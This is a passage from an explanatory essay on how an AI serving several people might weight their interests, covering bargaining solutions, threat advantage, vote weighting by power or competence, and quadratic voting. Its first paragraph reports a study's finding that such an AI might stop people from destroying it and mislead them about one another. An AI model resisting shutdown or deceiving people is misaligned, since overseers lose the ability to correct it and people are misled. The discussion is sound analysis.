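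Heitzig and Potham list other possible side effects. The AI would probably let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, since destroying it would permanently end its help. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. The results come from proofs and small constructed examples, and Heitzig and Potham haven't yet studied people's power over other people. Ben's influence over Ada therefore matters to the AI only through its effect on which goals each can reach.

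They suggest a compromise in which the AI gives more weight to the goals a person probably has, and updates its estimates as it learns. This AI would probably choose the laundry room, but it could misread Ada's constraints or mistakes and give her power to do things she doesn't want to do.

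## Bargaining strength as a source of weight

So far we have assumed that an AI's designers choose the weights, and asked which weights are right. But people sometimes have to agree on how an AI will treat them before anyone builds or buys it, and a person who can manage without the others can refuse a weight that seems too small. Ben's weight might then depend on what he could get without an agreement, whether or not that is fair.

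Suppose Ada cooks, Ben owns a van, and they are thinking of starting a catering business. An AI would run it and decide whose wishes to follow on hours, menus and pay. Together Ada and Ben could produce 100 units of utility a week, which the AI could divide between them in any way. In game theory, the disagreement point is what each would get if they didn't agree to start the business.

### The Nash solution

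The best-known rule for such cases comes from the mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. It picks the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point:

(a − a₀)(b − b₀)

Here a and b are the utilities that Ada and Ben get from the deal, and a₀ and b₀ are what they would get without one. If both would get nothing without a deal, the product is a(100 − a), which is largest when a is 50, so they split the 100 units equally. Now suppose Ben could make 60 units on his own by using his van for deliveries, while Ada would still get nothing. His gain from the deal is 100 − a − 60, so the product is a(40 − a). This is largest when a is 20, so Ada gets 20 and Ben gets 80.

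In both cases, each person gets what they would have had without a deal, plus half the surplus the deal creates. Ben's share is therefore 50 + (b₀ − a₀)/2.

An asymmetric version of the rule lets the surplus divide unevenly:

(a − a₀)^(1−α) · (b − b₀)^α

The number α, between 0 and 1, is Ben's share of the surplus, which is one half in the original rule. It can stand for advantages that the disagreement point leaves out, such as patience or skill at negotiating. If α is 0.75, Ben gets 75 units when both would otherwise have nothing, and 90 when he could make 60 alone.

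In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash describes two ways to reach a solution. One models the negotiation move by move, and the other lists properties that any reasonable solution should have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), only Nash's rule has all four of the following:

- Nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.
- People in identical positions get identical payoffs.
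- The units in which anyone's utility is measured make no difference.
- Applying the rule doesn't set off new bargaining among smaller groups over their shares.

But the rule can leave someone worse off when new outcomes are added to the bargaining, even if all of them are more favourable to that person. No known rule has every property people might want.

The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of each person's utility, which matters when an AI infers utilities from behaviour. If the AI mistakes Ada's unreliable choices for weak preferences and estimates all her utilities at a sixth of their true size, the product for every possible deal also shrinks to a sixth, so the same deal still comes out best. The Nash solution therefore stops competence from acting as a hidden weight, at least when a person is equally careless about everything. But a person's opportunities still influence which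 deal is chosen, because they affect the disagreement point.

When people can't simply divide a total, a bargain can amount to a set of weights. *Gains from trade through compromise* describes a future controlled by deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, and animal welfarists. It gives Nash solutions for an even balance of power and for an 80–20 balance. To see how the balance affects the result, suppose each side rates its own plan at 100, the other's plan at 0 and a compromise at 80. If they can't agree, they will fight and the winner will decide everything. With even odds, each side expects 50 from a fight, and the Nash solution is the compromise.

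If the ecologists would win a fight four times out of five, they expect 80 from fighting and the welfarists expect 20. The compromise is then no better for the ecologists than fighting, so the Nash solution becomes a lottery between the compromise and the ecologists' plan. The lottery is worth 87.5 to the ecologists and 50 to the welfarists, so both sides still do better than they would by fighting. But an AI maximising a weighted sum would reach this result only if it counted the ecologists' utility four times as much as the welfarists'.

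### Threat advantage

Richard Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) applies bargaining theory to a quarrel between neighbours. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each can hear the other. The table gives their utilities for an evening, with Luke's first.

| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| Luke is silent | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
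| Luke plays | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

Braithwaite assumed that if they couldn't agree, both would play. This is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Matthew has a threat advantage, because he can press for better terms by threatening not to agree. Braithwaite wanted their gains from agreeing to match an independent measure of fair gains, and he recommended that Matthew play 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

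On the same payoffs, the Nash solution leaves Luke much worse off, giving Matthew 13 of every 14 evenings, or about 93 percent. If failing to agree meant that neither played, Matthew's share would fall to 69 percent. So a large part of his advantage comes from assuming that without a deal, both would play at once.

The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1958 that this isn't what fairness means. In his example, Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether anyone else is playing, while Luke plays violin sonatas. Matthew has nothing to gain from an agreement, so a rule of this kind lets him drum whenever he likes. His share depends on how well he tolerates noise, which seems irrelevant to how many evenings he should have. An AI that used such a rule would favour whichever catering partner would lose least if the business failed.

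Rawls's alternative was to change what the bargainers know. In what he called the original position, people agree on principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, they know nothing about their own characteristics or their social and historical circumstances. Nobody can then tailor the principles to their own position, and Rawls concludes in *Theory of Justice* that whatever they agree on is the result of a fair bargain.

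Suppose Ada and Ben had to choose a rule before learning which of them owned the van. The Nash solution would give each an even chance of 80 units or 20. An equal split would give each 50 for certain. Both rules give each person 50 on average, so anyone at all cautious would choose the equal split. (Rawls allows inequalities that work to everyone's advantage.) Choosing a rule this way satisfies power-invariant weighting, because people who don't know how much power they have can't use it to get more weight.

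But Ben does own the van. Once he finds out, he may well leave, because an equal split gives him 50 units and he could make 60 alone.

David Gauthier defended bargaining for this reason in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted moral rules that each person could follow to their own advantage, so that everyone would have a reason to keep them. A rule that leaves Ben worse off than he would be without it gives him no such reason.

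But Gauthier didn't accept every disagreement point. His bargainers can't count what they would gain by coercing one another, or threaten to harm the other side in ways that would also harm themselves. If Ben had stolen the van from Ada, he couldn't count it as something he would have without a deal. Gauthier also preferred a rule that compares each person's gain with the largest gain that person could get. In the van example, the largest possible gain is 40 for each, so Ada still gets 20 and Ben 80. On Braithwaite's payoffs, if both would play without a deal, the rule gives Matthew 7 of every 11 evenings.

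Excluding coercion removes the worst kinds of threat advantage but leaves the ordinary kinds. If Ben inherited the van and Ada spent her savings on medical bills, nobody has coerced anybody, but Ada still gets a quarter of what Ben gets. Gauthier could say that Ben owes her nothing for her bad luck. People who disagree with Gauthier about that will also disagree with him about the weights.

People might also not keep such a bargain. Gauthier argued that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser, someone who cooperates with other cooperators even when they would gain by cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics doubt whether people can tell who is a constrained maximiser. A jointly owned AI might help, because the parties could build the terms into it, but they would need a way to check that it followed them.

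### Scaling utilities by the value of control

Stuart Armstrong's 2013 post *Gains from trade* makes each party's power a factor in how its utility is scaled. Armstrong thought a much stronger party would never accept a scale that ignored its strength. In his example, the New Republic, which spans a galaxy, meets a slug that may or may not own one leaf. If an AI scaled their utilities without regard to power and added them up, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production would go to the slug.

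Armstrong's scheme assigns each party a utility of 0 at the disagreement point, and a utility of 1 if it gained complete control over what the other party does. The two parties then maximise the sum of their utilities. Control of the slug would bring the Republic one leaf, so a single leaf counts as one unit for the Republic. Control of the Republic would bring the slug a galaxy of leaves, and all of them together also count as one unit. Even a small loss to the Republic therefore outweighs almost anything the slug could gain.

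The example is less convincing than it looks because it doesn't separate power from numbers. Armstrong points out that the Republic combines the preferences of countless individuals, so an AI that gave the slug and every citizen equal weight, regardless of power, would also side with the Republic.

Suppose Ben has 60 units of money, Ada has 40, and each values every unit equally. Ada would gain 60 by controlling Ben, so the scheme divides her utility by 60. Ben would gain 40 by controlling Ada, so it divides his by 40. Their relative weights are therefore 0.4 for Ada and 0.6 for Ben, the same as their shares of the money. Yet the AI gives Ben all 100 units, because moving a unit from Ada to Ben always adds more to the weighted total than it subtracts.

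Wei Dai objected in the comments on the post that the scheme gives everything to one person even if they have only slightly more than the other, and that a slight change the other way reverses the result. Armstrong replied that any rule that maximises a sum will pick one end when the possible outcomes lie on a straight line, and that in real life people usually value extra resources less as they get more. Such diminishing returns make the result less extreme but don't remove the problem. If each person's utility is the square root of their money, Ben ends up with about 73 units and Ada with 27, so she still loses almost a third of what she had. The Nash solution would leave them with 60 and 40, because in this example a deal creates no surplus.

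In Wei Dai's other objection, Alice and Bob each start with one unit of a resource. Alice values all units equally. Bob values his first unit as much as she does, the next 0.9 units only a ninth as much, and anything beyond that not at all. Controlling Alice would be worth 0.1 to him, so the scheme multiplies his utility by ten. He ends up with 1.9 of the two units, although he had little use for more than one.

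Another commenter added that someone might refuse an offer that would benefit both sides. Suppose Ben has 51 units and Ada has 49, and before they bargain, Ben can accept an offer that gives him 10 more units and Ada 14 more, leaving him with 61 and her with 63. Since the scheme gives everything to whoever is ahead, he should turn the offer down. Fixing the disagreement point before the offer arrives would avoid this, but then someone has to decide how far back to set it.

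Armstrong accepts that his scheme can leave a party worse off than no deal, though nobody can lose more than they could have gained by controlling the other side. He argues that people who don't yet know whom they will meet should accept this risk, because they are as likely to gain from the scheme as to lose. One commenter objected that this argument adds up utilities that the scheme scales differently for different encounters. Others pointed out that people usually have a rough idea of whether they are stronger or weaker than those they deal with. Ada knows that most people who own businesses have more than she does, so she can't expect her gains and losses to balance.

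The scheme would also reward people for caring less. Someone who learned to want almost nothing from others would have their remaining wishes scaled up enormously, and someone who only pretended to would get the same benefit. Armstrong agreed that lying was a severe problem for the scheme.

### Shifting weight to the better predictor

People who share an AI may disagree about what will happen as well as what they want. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that if two parties want the best bargain they can get, a jointly owned AI must gradually give more weight to the party whose beliefs better predict what the AI observes.

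Suppose Ben thinks there is a 0.9 probability that a street market will reopen in spring, and Ada thinks the probability is 0.3. They have to choose a policy, which specifies what the AI will do in each case. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs. Critch assumes that the AI can choose at random between policies at the start. Every Pareto optimal policy then maximises a weighted sum

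w₁E₁(u₁) + w₂E₂(u₂)

for some weights w₁ and w₂. Here 1 stands for Ada and 2 for Ben, and E₁(u₁) is the utility that Ada expects, given her own beliefs.

What Ada expects overall is an average over everything the AI might observe. Each observation o contributes the probability she gives it, P₁(o), multiplied by the utility she expects if it happens. The same is true of Ben. Since the AI can decide separately what to do after each observation, it does best overall by maximising, once it has seen o,

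w₁P₁(o)·E₁(u₁ | o) + w₂P₂(o)·E₂(u₂ | o)

The AI now multiplies each person's original weight by the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the weights start equal and the market reopens, Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ada's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing both by their total gives Ben 0.75 and Ada 0.25. If the market stays closed, Ben's weight falls to 0.125 and Ada's rises to 0.875. If Ben and Ada have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the AI maximises the fixed weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem.

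In effect, Ada and Ben are betting their weights against each other. Critch gives the example of a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 units and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27 units, compared with 20 from splitting it evenly. Critch proves that no AI with fixed weights could carry out this agreement.

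But the bet produces 30 units in total whatever colour the robot sees, and sharing always produces 40. Alice and Bob both know this, and they prefer the bet only because each expects to win it. If Alice is right about the sensors, Bob's true expected payoff is 3 units. An AI that cared about how people's lives went would have a good reason to refuse the bet, even though both had asked for it.

The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that both parties know the AI's policy and each other's beliefs, that they still disagree after taking those beliefs into account, and that the AI knows what both of them want and believe. It does not determine the starting weights, since even ignoring one party completely is Pareto optimal. Critch points out that it also does not account for what the parties could get without a deal, or for their incentives to misreport their beliefs and wishes.

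The assumption about beliefs is probably the least realistic one when people differ in power. If Ben reads the trade press and has a friend on the council, Ada should suspect that he knows something about the market that she doesn't, and either move her estimate towards his or decline to bet. Critch accepts that the theorem doesn't fit such cases, and suggests that Ada might give up some weight in exchange for Ben's information. If she bets anyway, his better access to information gives him control. After ten events like the reopening of the market, his weight would be about 59,000 times hers.

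That would be a large violation of power-invariant weighting. It would also go further than giving extra votes to experts, since Ben's skill at predicting markets would give him more say over what the business is for. Ben could argue that Ada agreed to the terms in advance and could have won. This is a good defence if she knew as much as he did, which Critch assumes.

### Would the powerful accept equal weights?

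The practical case for counting power is that an arrangement has to be acceptable to people who could wreck it. Critch warns that if parties can't agree on a shared AI, they may build separate ones that compete. Between states, this competition could become an arms race that leaves less time to make the systems safe. Ada could be worse off after such a race than under a shared AI that gave her a small weight.

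This argument supports giving Ben at least what he could get elsewhere, but it doesn't show that he should also have half of the surplus. He will refuse 50 units if he can make 60 alone, but he would gain by accepting 61, which would leave Ada 39 instead of the 20 she gets under the Nash solution. He might hold out for more, but if the talks fail, he loses too. So a designer could aim for equal treatment and depart from it only as far as necessary to keep everyone in the agreement.

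The argument also assumes that the powerful will insist on a weight that matches their power. Participants in a 2025 forum discussion of the post *Moral Alignment* disagreed about this when discussing Yudkowsky's CEV, which would follow humanity's better-informed wishes. One said that if CEV is a bargain, it will greatly overrepresent powerful people such as heads of state and the staff of AI companies. This participant knew of no bargain that had given everyone in the world equal weight, and expected a few powerful people to negotiate an ad hoc split.

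Another participant replied that equal weight for every living human is the most natural point of agreement. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out. Once someone argues for a larger share, everyone else can do the same, and each will have a different figure in mind. The participant thought that almost any reasonable division would be so much better than a fight over world domination that the details weren't worth quarrelling about. Simple principles would also be easier to check in an AI's instructions, and many countries already govern themselves by something fairly close to one person, one vote.

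Evolutionary models give this reply some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which pairs of people each claim a third, a half or two thirds of a good, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. Strategies that earn more become more common. Suppose that at first half the population claims two thirds, a third claims half, and a sixth claims a third. Those who claim two thirds do worst, because few of the people they meet claim only a third. If each strategy grows in proportion to its average payoff, 59 percent of the population claims half after three rounds, and that share keeps rising.

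However, the same model has another stable outcome, in which half the population claims two thirds and the other half claims one third. Anyone who claims half will clash with those who claim two thirds, and so earn only a quarter on average, compared with a third for everybody else. Even people with equal power can therefore get stuck with unequal shares. The model also does not cover people like Ben, who would still have something if the bargaining failed.

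Equal votes may also depend on a balance of power that AI could upset. Another participant in the forum discussion attributed democracy to the self-interest of governments, mostly Western ones, rather than to benevolence. If governments share power because they need their citizens' work, they will have less reason to share it once AI can do that work. Equal weights would then be harder to obtain, which is arguably a reason to settle on them while most people still have something to bargain with.

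A bargain can include only those who are able to bargain. One participant defended leaving animals out of CEV, arguing that people need to coordinate with each other to build the AI but don't need to coordinate with animals. Animals would then be protected only if enough humans wanted that. By the same reasoning, future generations and very young children would have to rely on other people's concern. This reasoning is a poor account of whose interests matter, though it may accurately predict who will decide.

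Giving everyone an equal place in the negotiations doesn't solve the problem of threats either. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) examines a version of CEV in which a delegate bargains for each person, on the understanding that a random draw will settle any vote. Suppose there are 1,000 people and, if they can't agree, one chosen at random will decide everything. One of them, Bill, would use that chance to inflict 1,000 units of suffering on each of the others. Each of them therefore faces an expected suffering of about one unit, and would give up almost that much to change his mind. Bill could demand ten times more if he wanted to inflict ten times the suffering.

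Bill has the same chance as everyone else, and his advantage comes entirely from malice. One suggested fix is to let delegates propose only actions that leave nobody worse off. But according to the post, in a very large group, anything a powerful AI did would leave somebody worse off, and so would doing nothing.

### Weights that reward taking power

If an AI gives more weight to people with more power, people have an extra reason to acquire power, including by harming others. Under the Nash solution, Ben gains half a unit for each unit he adds to what he could make alone, and the same for each unit he takes away from what Ada could make alone. If Ada could make 20 units a week alone by selling lunches from a stall, Ben would get 70 from the deal. If he persuaded the council to refuse her a stall, he would get 80, so an AI that carried out this bargain would reward him with an extra 10 units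 a week for sabotaging her.

Gauthier's rule against coercion might exclude such a case, but the AI would need to know how each person got what they have. One could argue that Ben deserves something for going without holidays for years to buy the van. But he would have the same bargaining strength if he had won it in a raffle or stolen it, because the disagreement point doesn't depend on how he got it.

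The effects can also build up. Let s be Ben's share of the resources that he and Ada have between them, and suppose that in each period an AI divides up new resources according to weights that depend on the previous shares. Ben's next share is

s′ = s^r / (s^r + (1 − s)^r)

where r determines how strongly power affects weight. If r is 1, weights are proportional to power, and a share of 60 percent stays at 60 percent. If r is 2, weights rise with the square of power. Ben starts with 1.5 times as much as Ada, and the ratio squares in every period. His share goes from 60 percent to 69, then 84, then 96.

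Weights could rise faster than power if Ben used his influence to change the rules in his favour, or if the AI maximised a weighted sum that gave most of what was at stake to the person with the larger weight. This is a toy model, and in practice factors such as taxes or competition might make the shares more equal again.

Proportional weights leave everyone's share where it was. This can make them seem neutral, but it also makes the results of any theft permanent. If Ben gets his share up to 70 percent by fraud, proportional weights keep it at 70 percent in every later period. With r at one half it would fall to about 60 percent and then 55, and with equal weights it would return to 50 at once. Ben would risk losing much more in a fight for power under proportional weights, because he could keep what he gained. Equal weights don't remove the temptation altogether, since someone who seized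 control of the AI could replace the weights.

Concentrated power may also make the future worse by the standards of many of the people who hold it. *The value of moral diversity*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, uses models to suggest that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million, if they differ from one another as much as people chosen at random. One reason is that a larger group is more likely to include someone who is both strongly committed to doing good and right about what is good. If one person in 10,000 is like this, the chance of including at least one is about 0.1 percent in a group of ten and 63 percent in a group of 10,000. That person could then trade with others who care about different things.

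Another reason concerns things that everyone values a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own one distant galaxy. Each person values a galaxy filled with simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as one filled with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations, and cares almost nothing for other people's simulations. Acting alone, each chooses simulations. But if they all agree to create what everybody values, each gets a million galaxies of it, which they value a thousand times as much as one galaxy of simulations. If only 100 people owned all the galaxies, no such deal would be worth making, because each would get 100 times as many galaxies as they own, but filled with something they value only a thousandth as much.

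If a single powerholder could destroy a great deal, having more powerholders would also raise the chance of including someone who would do it. Given Forethought's guess about how rare such people are, adding powerholders beyond about 10,000 does more harm than good in that model. Forethought considers this danger fairly unlikely and stresses that all the numbers depend on rough guesses.

In these models, the score depends on the number of powerholders, not on weights, so a world in which the richest million people bargained as equals could score well while leaving out everyone else. Rich people are also probably more alike than a million people chosen at random, which would reduce the benefit. Forethought thinks the true optimum is probably higher than its range, and notes that extreme concentration of power is unfair and often arises illegitimately, for example through coups.

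## Equal votes, and extra votes for better judges

People who could manage without an agreement have an advantage in bargaining. That advantage mostly doesn't count in elections, where each person gets one vote. Suppose an AI manages the water supply in the village where Ada and Ben live. In a dry summer, there is enough spare water for the vegetable gardens, which Ada wants, or the swimming pool, which Ben wants, but not both. The AI could ask everyone and do what most of them prefer.

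### Anonymity and May's theorem

A voting rule is anonymous if swapping the names of the voters never changes the result. Under such a rule, if Ada and Ben traded ballots, the AI would do the same as before. This excludes most ways of giving Ben a bigger vote, because if the two disagreed in a close contest, the trade would move the bigger vote to the other side and could change the result.

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that for a choice between two options, only majority rule meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets them out:

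- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- It is anonymous.
- If every voter switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality).
- If an option is winning or tied and more voters switch to it, it wins (positive responsiveness).

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the sides are equal and every voter switches, the numbers stay the same, so the result must stay the same too. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, any lead then breaks the tie in favor of the side with more votes.

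Someone who wants Ben to have a bigger vote can reject anonymity, so the theorem doesn't show they are wrong. The usual argument for anonymity is about equal standing. Ada and Ben disagree about the water and have to live with the same decision. If Ben's vote counts double, the other villagers are treating his interests or his judgment as worth more than Ada's, and they owe her a reason she could accept. Philosophers such as Thomas Christiano and Jeremy Waldron defend democracy on roughly these grounds. On this view, an equal vote matters even to someone whose vote will almost never decide anything.

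Anonymity also guarantees power-invariant weighting of the votes people cast. Ben can't get a second vote by becoming richer or better informed, but he can still persuade his neighbours, and he can vote at noon, when Ada is at work.

### Equal votes and equal power

A person's share of the votes can be a poor guide to their power. Suppose three people own a well together and have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a decision takes 51. Any two of them can reach 51, and none of them can alone.

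The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in the 1960s, measures how often each voter could make the difference. LibreTexts' *Calculating Power* explains the method. You list every group that has enough votes to win, then count its critical members, meaning those whose departure would make it lose. A voter's power is their share of the total count. Here the winning groups are the three pairs and the full set of three. Both members of each pair are critical, but nobody in the full set is, because the other two would still win. Each owner therefore accounts for two of the six counts and has a third of the power, whether they hold 2 votes or 49. The results are always the same as if each owner had one vote, so this rule is anonymous although its weights are unequal.

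A voter can also have many votes but no power. In the 1960s the six districts on the county board of Nassau, in New York State, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and 58 were enough to win. Moravian University's *Calculating Power* finds that the three largest districts had a third of the power each and the others had none. Any two of the largest could win together, but one of them with all three smaller districts would have at most 56 votes, so North Hempstead could never change a result with its 21 votes, 18 percent of the total.

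Designers who want a particular distribution of power therefore have to work out which voting weights would produce it. De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues (2026) study this inverse problem for New York's counties, some of which still use boards of supervisors instead of districts with equal populations. They propose an adapted Banzhaf index for this purpose.

The standard index treats every possible group of voters as equally likely, but in practice some groups form more often than others. If six of ten villagers are swimmers who vote together every summer, the index gives each of the four gardeners a tenth of the power, even though they never affect the outcome. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) gives such standing majorities as one reason to look for alternatives to majority rule. The problem can also arise in training chatbots. Halpern and colleagues report that developers often replace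 annotators' split judgments with the majority's answer before training the reward model, which discards the size of the minority.

### Weighting votes by competence

Now suppose the question is whether the village well is contaminated. Ada and Ben both want the right answer. Ben, a retired chemist, is right about such questions 90 percent of the time, and Ada is right 60 percent of the time. That is an obvious reason to listen to Ben more.

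Equal votes can still do well here if there are enough of them. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved the jury theorem. If voters all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. By majority vote, about 40 people like Ada would be as reliable as Ben, and 200 would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

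In a small group, weighting helps. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, give the rule that makes a correct decision most likely when judges err independently. Each judge's weight should be

log(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability that the judge is right. To see why, suppose the well is equally likely to be clean or contaminated. If Ben says that it is contaminated, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of contamination by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If Ada says that it is clean, she multiplies the odds the other way by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five people like Ada who all disagree with Ben multiply them by 1.5⁵, which is 7.6 and not enough to cancel his 9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so Ben has a weight of 2.20 and the five have 2.03 between them. A sixth would be enough to outvote him.

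In one of Abramowitz and Mattei's examples, three experts are right 60 percent of the time, a fourth 70 percent and a fifth 90 percent. With equal votes, the group is right 82 percent of the time. The best weights let the fifth expert decide everything, which raises this to 90 percent. Critch's jointly owned AI also shifts weight to the better predictor. But there one party gains at the other's expense, while everyone in the village benefits from the right answer about the well.

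### Plural voting and epistocracy

John Stuart Mill proposed something similar for parliamentary elections in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Almost every adult would have a vote, but employers, foremen, members of the professions and graduates would have extra votes because Mill thought they had shown more intelligence than average. He opposed giving extra votes for property, and wanted an examination through which a poor person could earn them. He also insisted that the educated should never have enough votes to overrule everyone else, so he would have rejected a formula that can let one expert decide the result alone.

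The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a modern version in *Against Democracy* (2016), which he calls epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Brennan argues that because an election imposes its result on everyone, including people who voted against it, everyone has a right to a competent decision, just as a defendant has a right to a jury that pays attention to the evidence. Possible reforms include a test for voters, extra votes for people who do well on it, and a council of experts with a veto. In another version, everyone votes, takes a test of basic political knowledge and gives their age, income and other details. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks. An AI could do this with little effort, and it would be a modest form of Yudkowsky's CEV that adds only knowledge.

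David Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know better than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. Ben may be right about the well, but that doesn't put him in charge of the village. Estlund holds that authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. He adds that educated people may share biases that undo the benefits of their education. If the best-informed villagers all own land uphill from the well, they may be too slow to suspect that their own fertiliser is contaminating it.

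Shared errors also undermine the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes can be correlated even if nobody influences anyone else, because people rely on the same evidence, learned the same methods or sit in the same noisy room. Suppose Ben and two other chemists all trust one laboratory report, so they are always right or wrong together. The formula gives them a combined weight of 6.6, just enough to outvote sixteen independent people like Ada, whose combined weight is 6.5. But the three chemists are a single source with a weight of 2.2. If the sixteen all disagreed with them, the odds would be about 73 to 1 that the sixteen were right.

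Correlated judgments also weaken the case for large electorates, since thousands of voters may have watched the same misleading news report. But experts are probably more likely than the general public to have had the same training, so giving them extra votes will probably count some evidence twice.

Someone has to decide who is competent. Abramowitz and Mattei model a fallible rater who estimates each expert's accuracy from how often the two of them would agree. In their example, a rater who is right only 60 percent of the time gives the best expert too little weight to decide alone, but the group is still right 89.8 percent of the time. So a well-meaning rater can make large mistakes without doing much damage. But if the rater is wrong more often than right, the best experts get negative weights and their votes count for the other side. A rater may also misjudge people on purpose. Officials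 in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress began to ban the tests in 1965.

The possible gain from weighting votes is often small too. Abramowitz and Mattei cite a simulation study in which the best weights did little better than equal ones when voters' competence followed a bell curve.

### Do the judges want the same thing?

Like quality weights for annotators, the formula makes sense only if all the judges are trying to find the same answer. The *Jury Theorems* entry states that a decision must be correct or incorrect whatever the voters think. The decision about the well meets this condition, but the choice between gardens and pool may not, since Ada isn't trying to find Ben's answer when she votes for the gardens.

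Suppose 100 villagers are like Ada and want the gardens, while 60 are like Ben and want the pool. The ballot is confusing, so people like Ada vote for what they want only 60 percent of the time, and people like Ben 90 percent. The pool wins by 94 votes to 66, although most villagers prefer the gardens. If the AI weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter votes for what they want, the pool's share of the vote rises from 59 to 78 percent.

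When people want different things, the correction has to go the other way and give more weight to the votes of people who slip more often. The gardens lead by 20 votes among people like Ada, and the pool leads by 48 among people like Ben. Dividing each lead by 2p − 1 undoes the average effect of the slips and gives 100 and 60, the true numbers. This doesn't work for a single vote, because nobody can tell whether it was a slip, so the AI would do better to give Ada a clearer ballot.

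This matters for methods that choose or weight the people who train AI systems. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that decides at each step whether to act on what it knows or ask a human teacher, and which teacher to ask. It considers what each teacher costs and how reliable they are, as measured by the rationality parameter β. In one test, the AI recommends academic conferences and can consult three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first answers at random and the second almost at random, so it makes sense to ask the third. The researchers point out that several well-known language-model projects treated their teachers as a single person, although the people involved disagreed in 23 to 37 percent of cases.

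In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) tested a simpler rule, which is to always ask the most expert teacher. They used four simulated teachers, each an expert on a different part of the task. Compared with asking a random teacher, the rule raised the average score from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on a balancing task, though the balancing results varied a lot between runs. The AI knew exactly how expert each teacher was, which the researchers say wouldn't be possible with real people.

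Both methods assume that all the teachers share the same values. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption and leave conflicting values outside the scope of their work. If a developer used such a method to find out what the village wants, the AI might put every question to Ben. Ada already loses influence when an AI mistakes her inconsistent choices for weak preferences, but this would be worse for her than any of the weights so far, because her preferences would not be counted at all.

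An AI could instead ask the best judges about facts and ask everyone about aims. Ben would estimate how much nitrate is in the well and how much water each project needs, and the whole village would decide what to do. But many questions combine facts and aims. Whether the well is safe enough to drink from depends on the nitrate level and on how much risk is acceptable to avoid inconvenience. A chemist who answers that question also decides how much risk is acceptable, perhaps without noticing.

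### Weighting by stake, and buying votes

Another reason to depart from equal votes, unrelated to competence, is that some people have more at stake than others. Posner and Weyl imagine a town where 10,000 people would each gain $100 from a park and 11,000 would each lose $2. The majority blocks the park, although the town would gain a net $978,000 from it.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey. They define a voter's stake as the difference in utility between the voter's preferred option and the other one. Majority rule maximises total utility if everyone has the same stake. If stakes differ, total utility is maximised by weighting each person's vote in proportion to their stake. This rule isn't anonymous, but it can still satisfy power-invariant weighting, since a person can have a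 lot at stake whether they are powerful or not. But the AI would need to know everyone's stake, and people would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

Quadratic voting tries to solve this by making people pay for votes. Each voter can buy as many as they like, and the total price in dollars is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The price of each additional vote therefore rises roughly in line with the number a person already has. Suppose everyone has the same chance of tipping the result, and people buy votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to them. Someone who would pay twice as much to get their way then buys about twice as many votes. The organisers return the money to all the voters in equal shares. The assumption of equal chances isn't quite right, but *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley, 2014) shows that the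 outcome becomes efficient as the number of voters grows.

"Efficient" here means maximising gains measured in money, which gives the rich the same advantage they have in unweighted cost-benefit analysis. In the earlier bus route example, an extra dollar was worth 48 times as much to Ada as to Ben. If they care equally about the water, Ben will buy 48 times as many votes as Ada. In effect, quadratic voting gives people Negishi weights.

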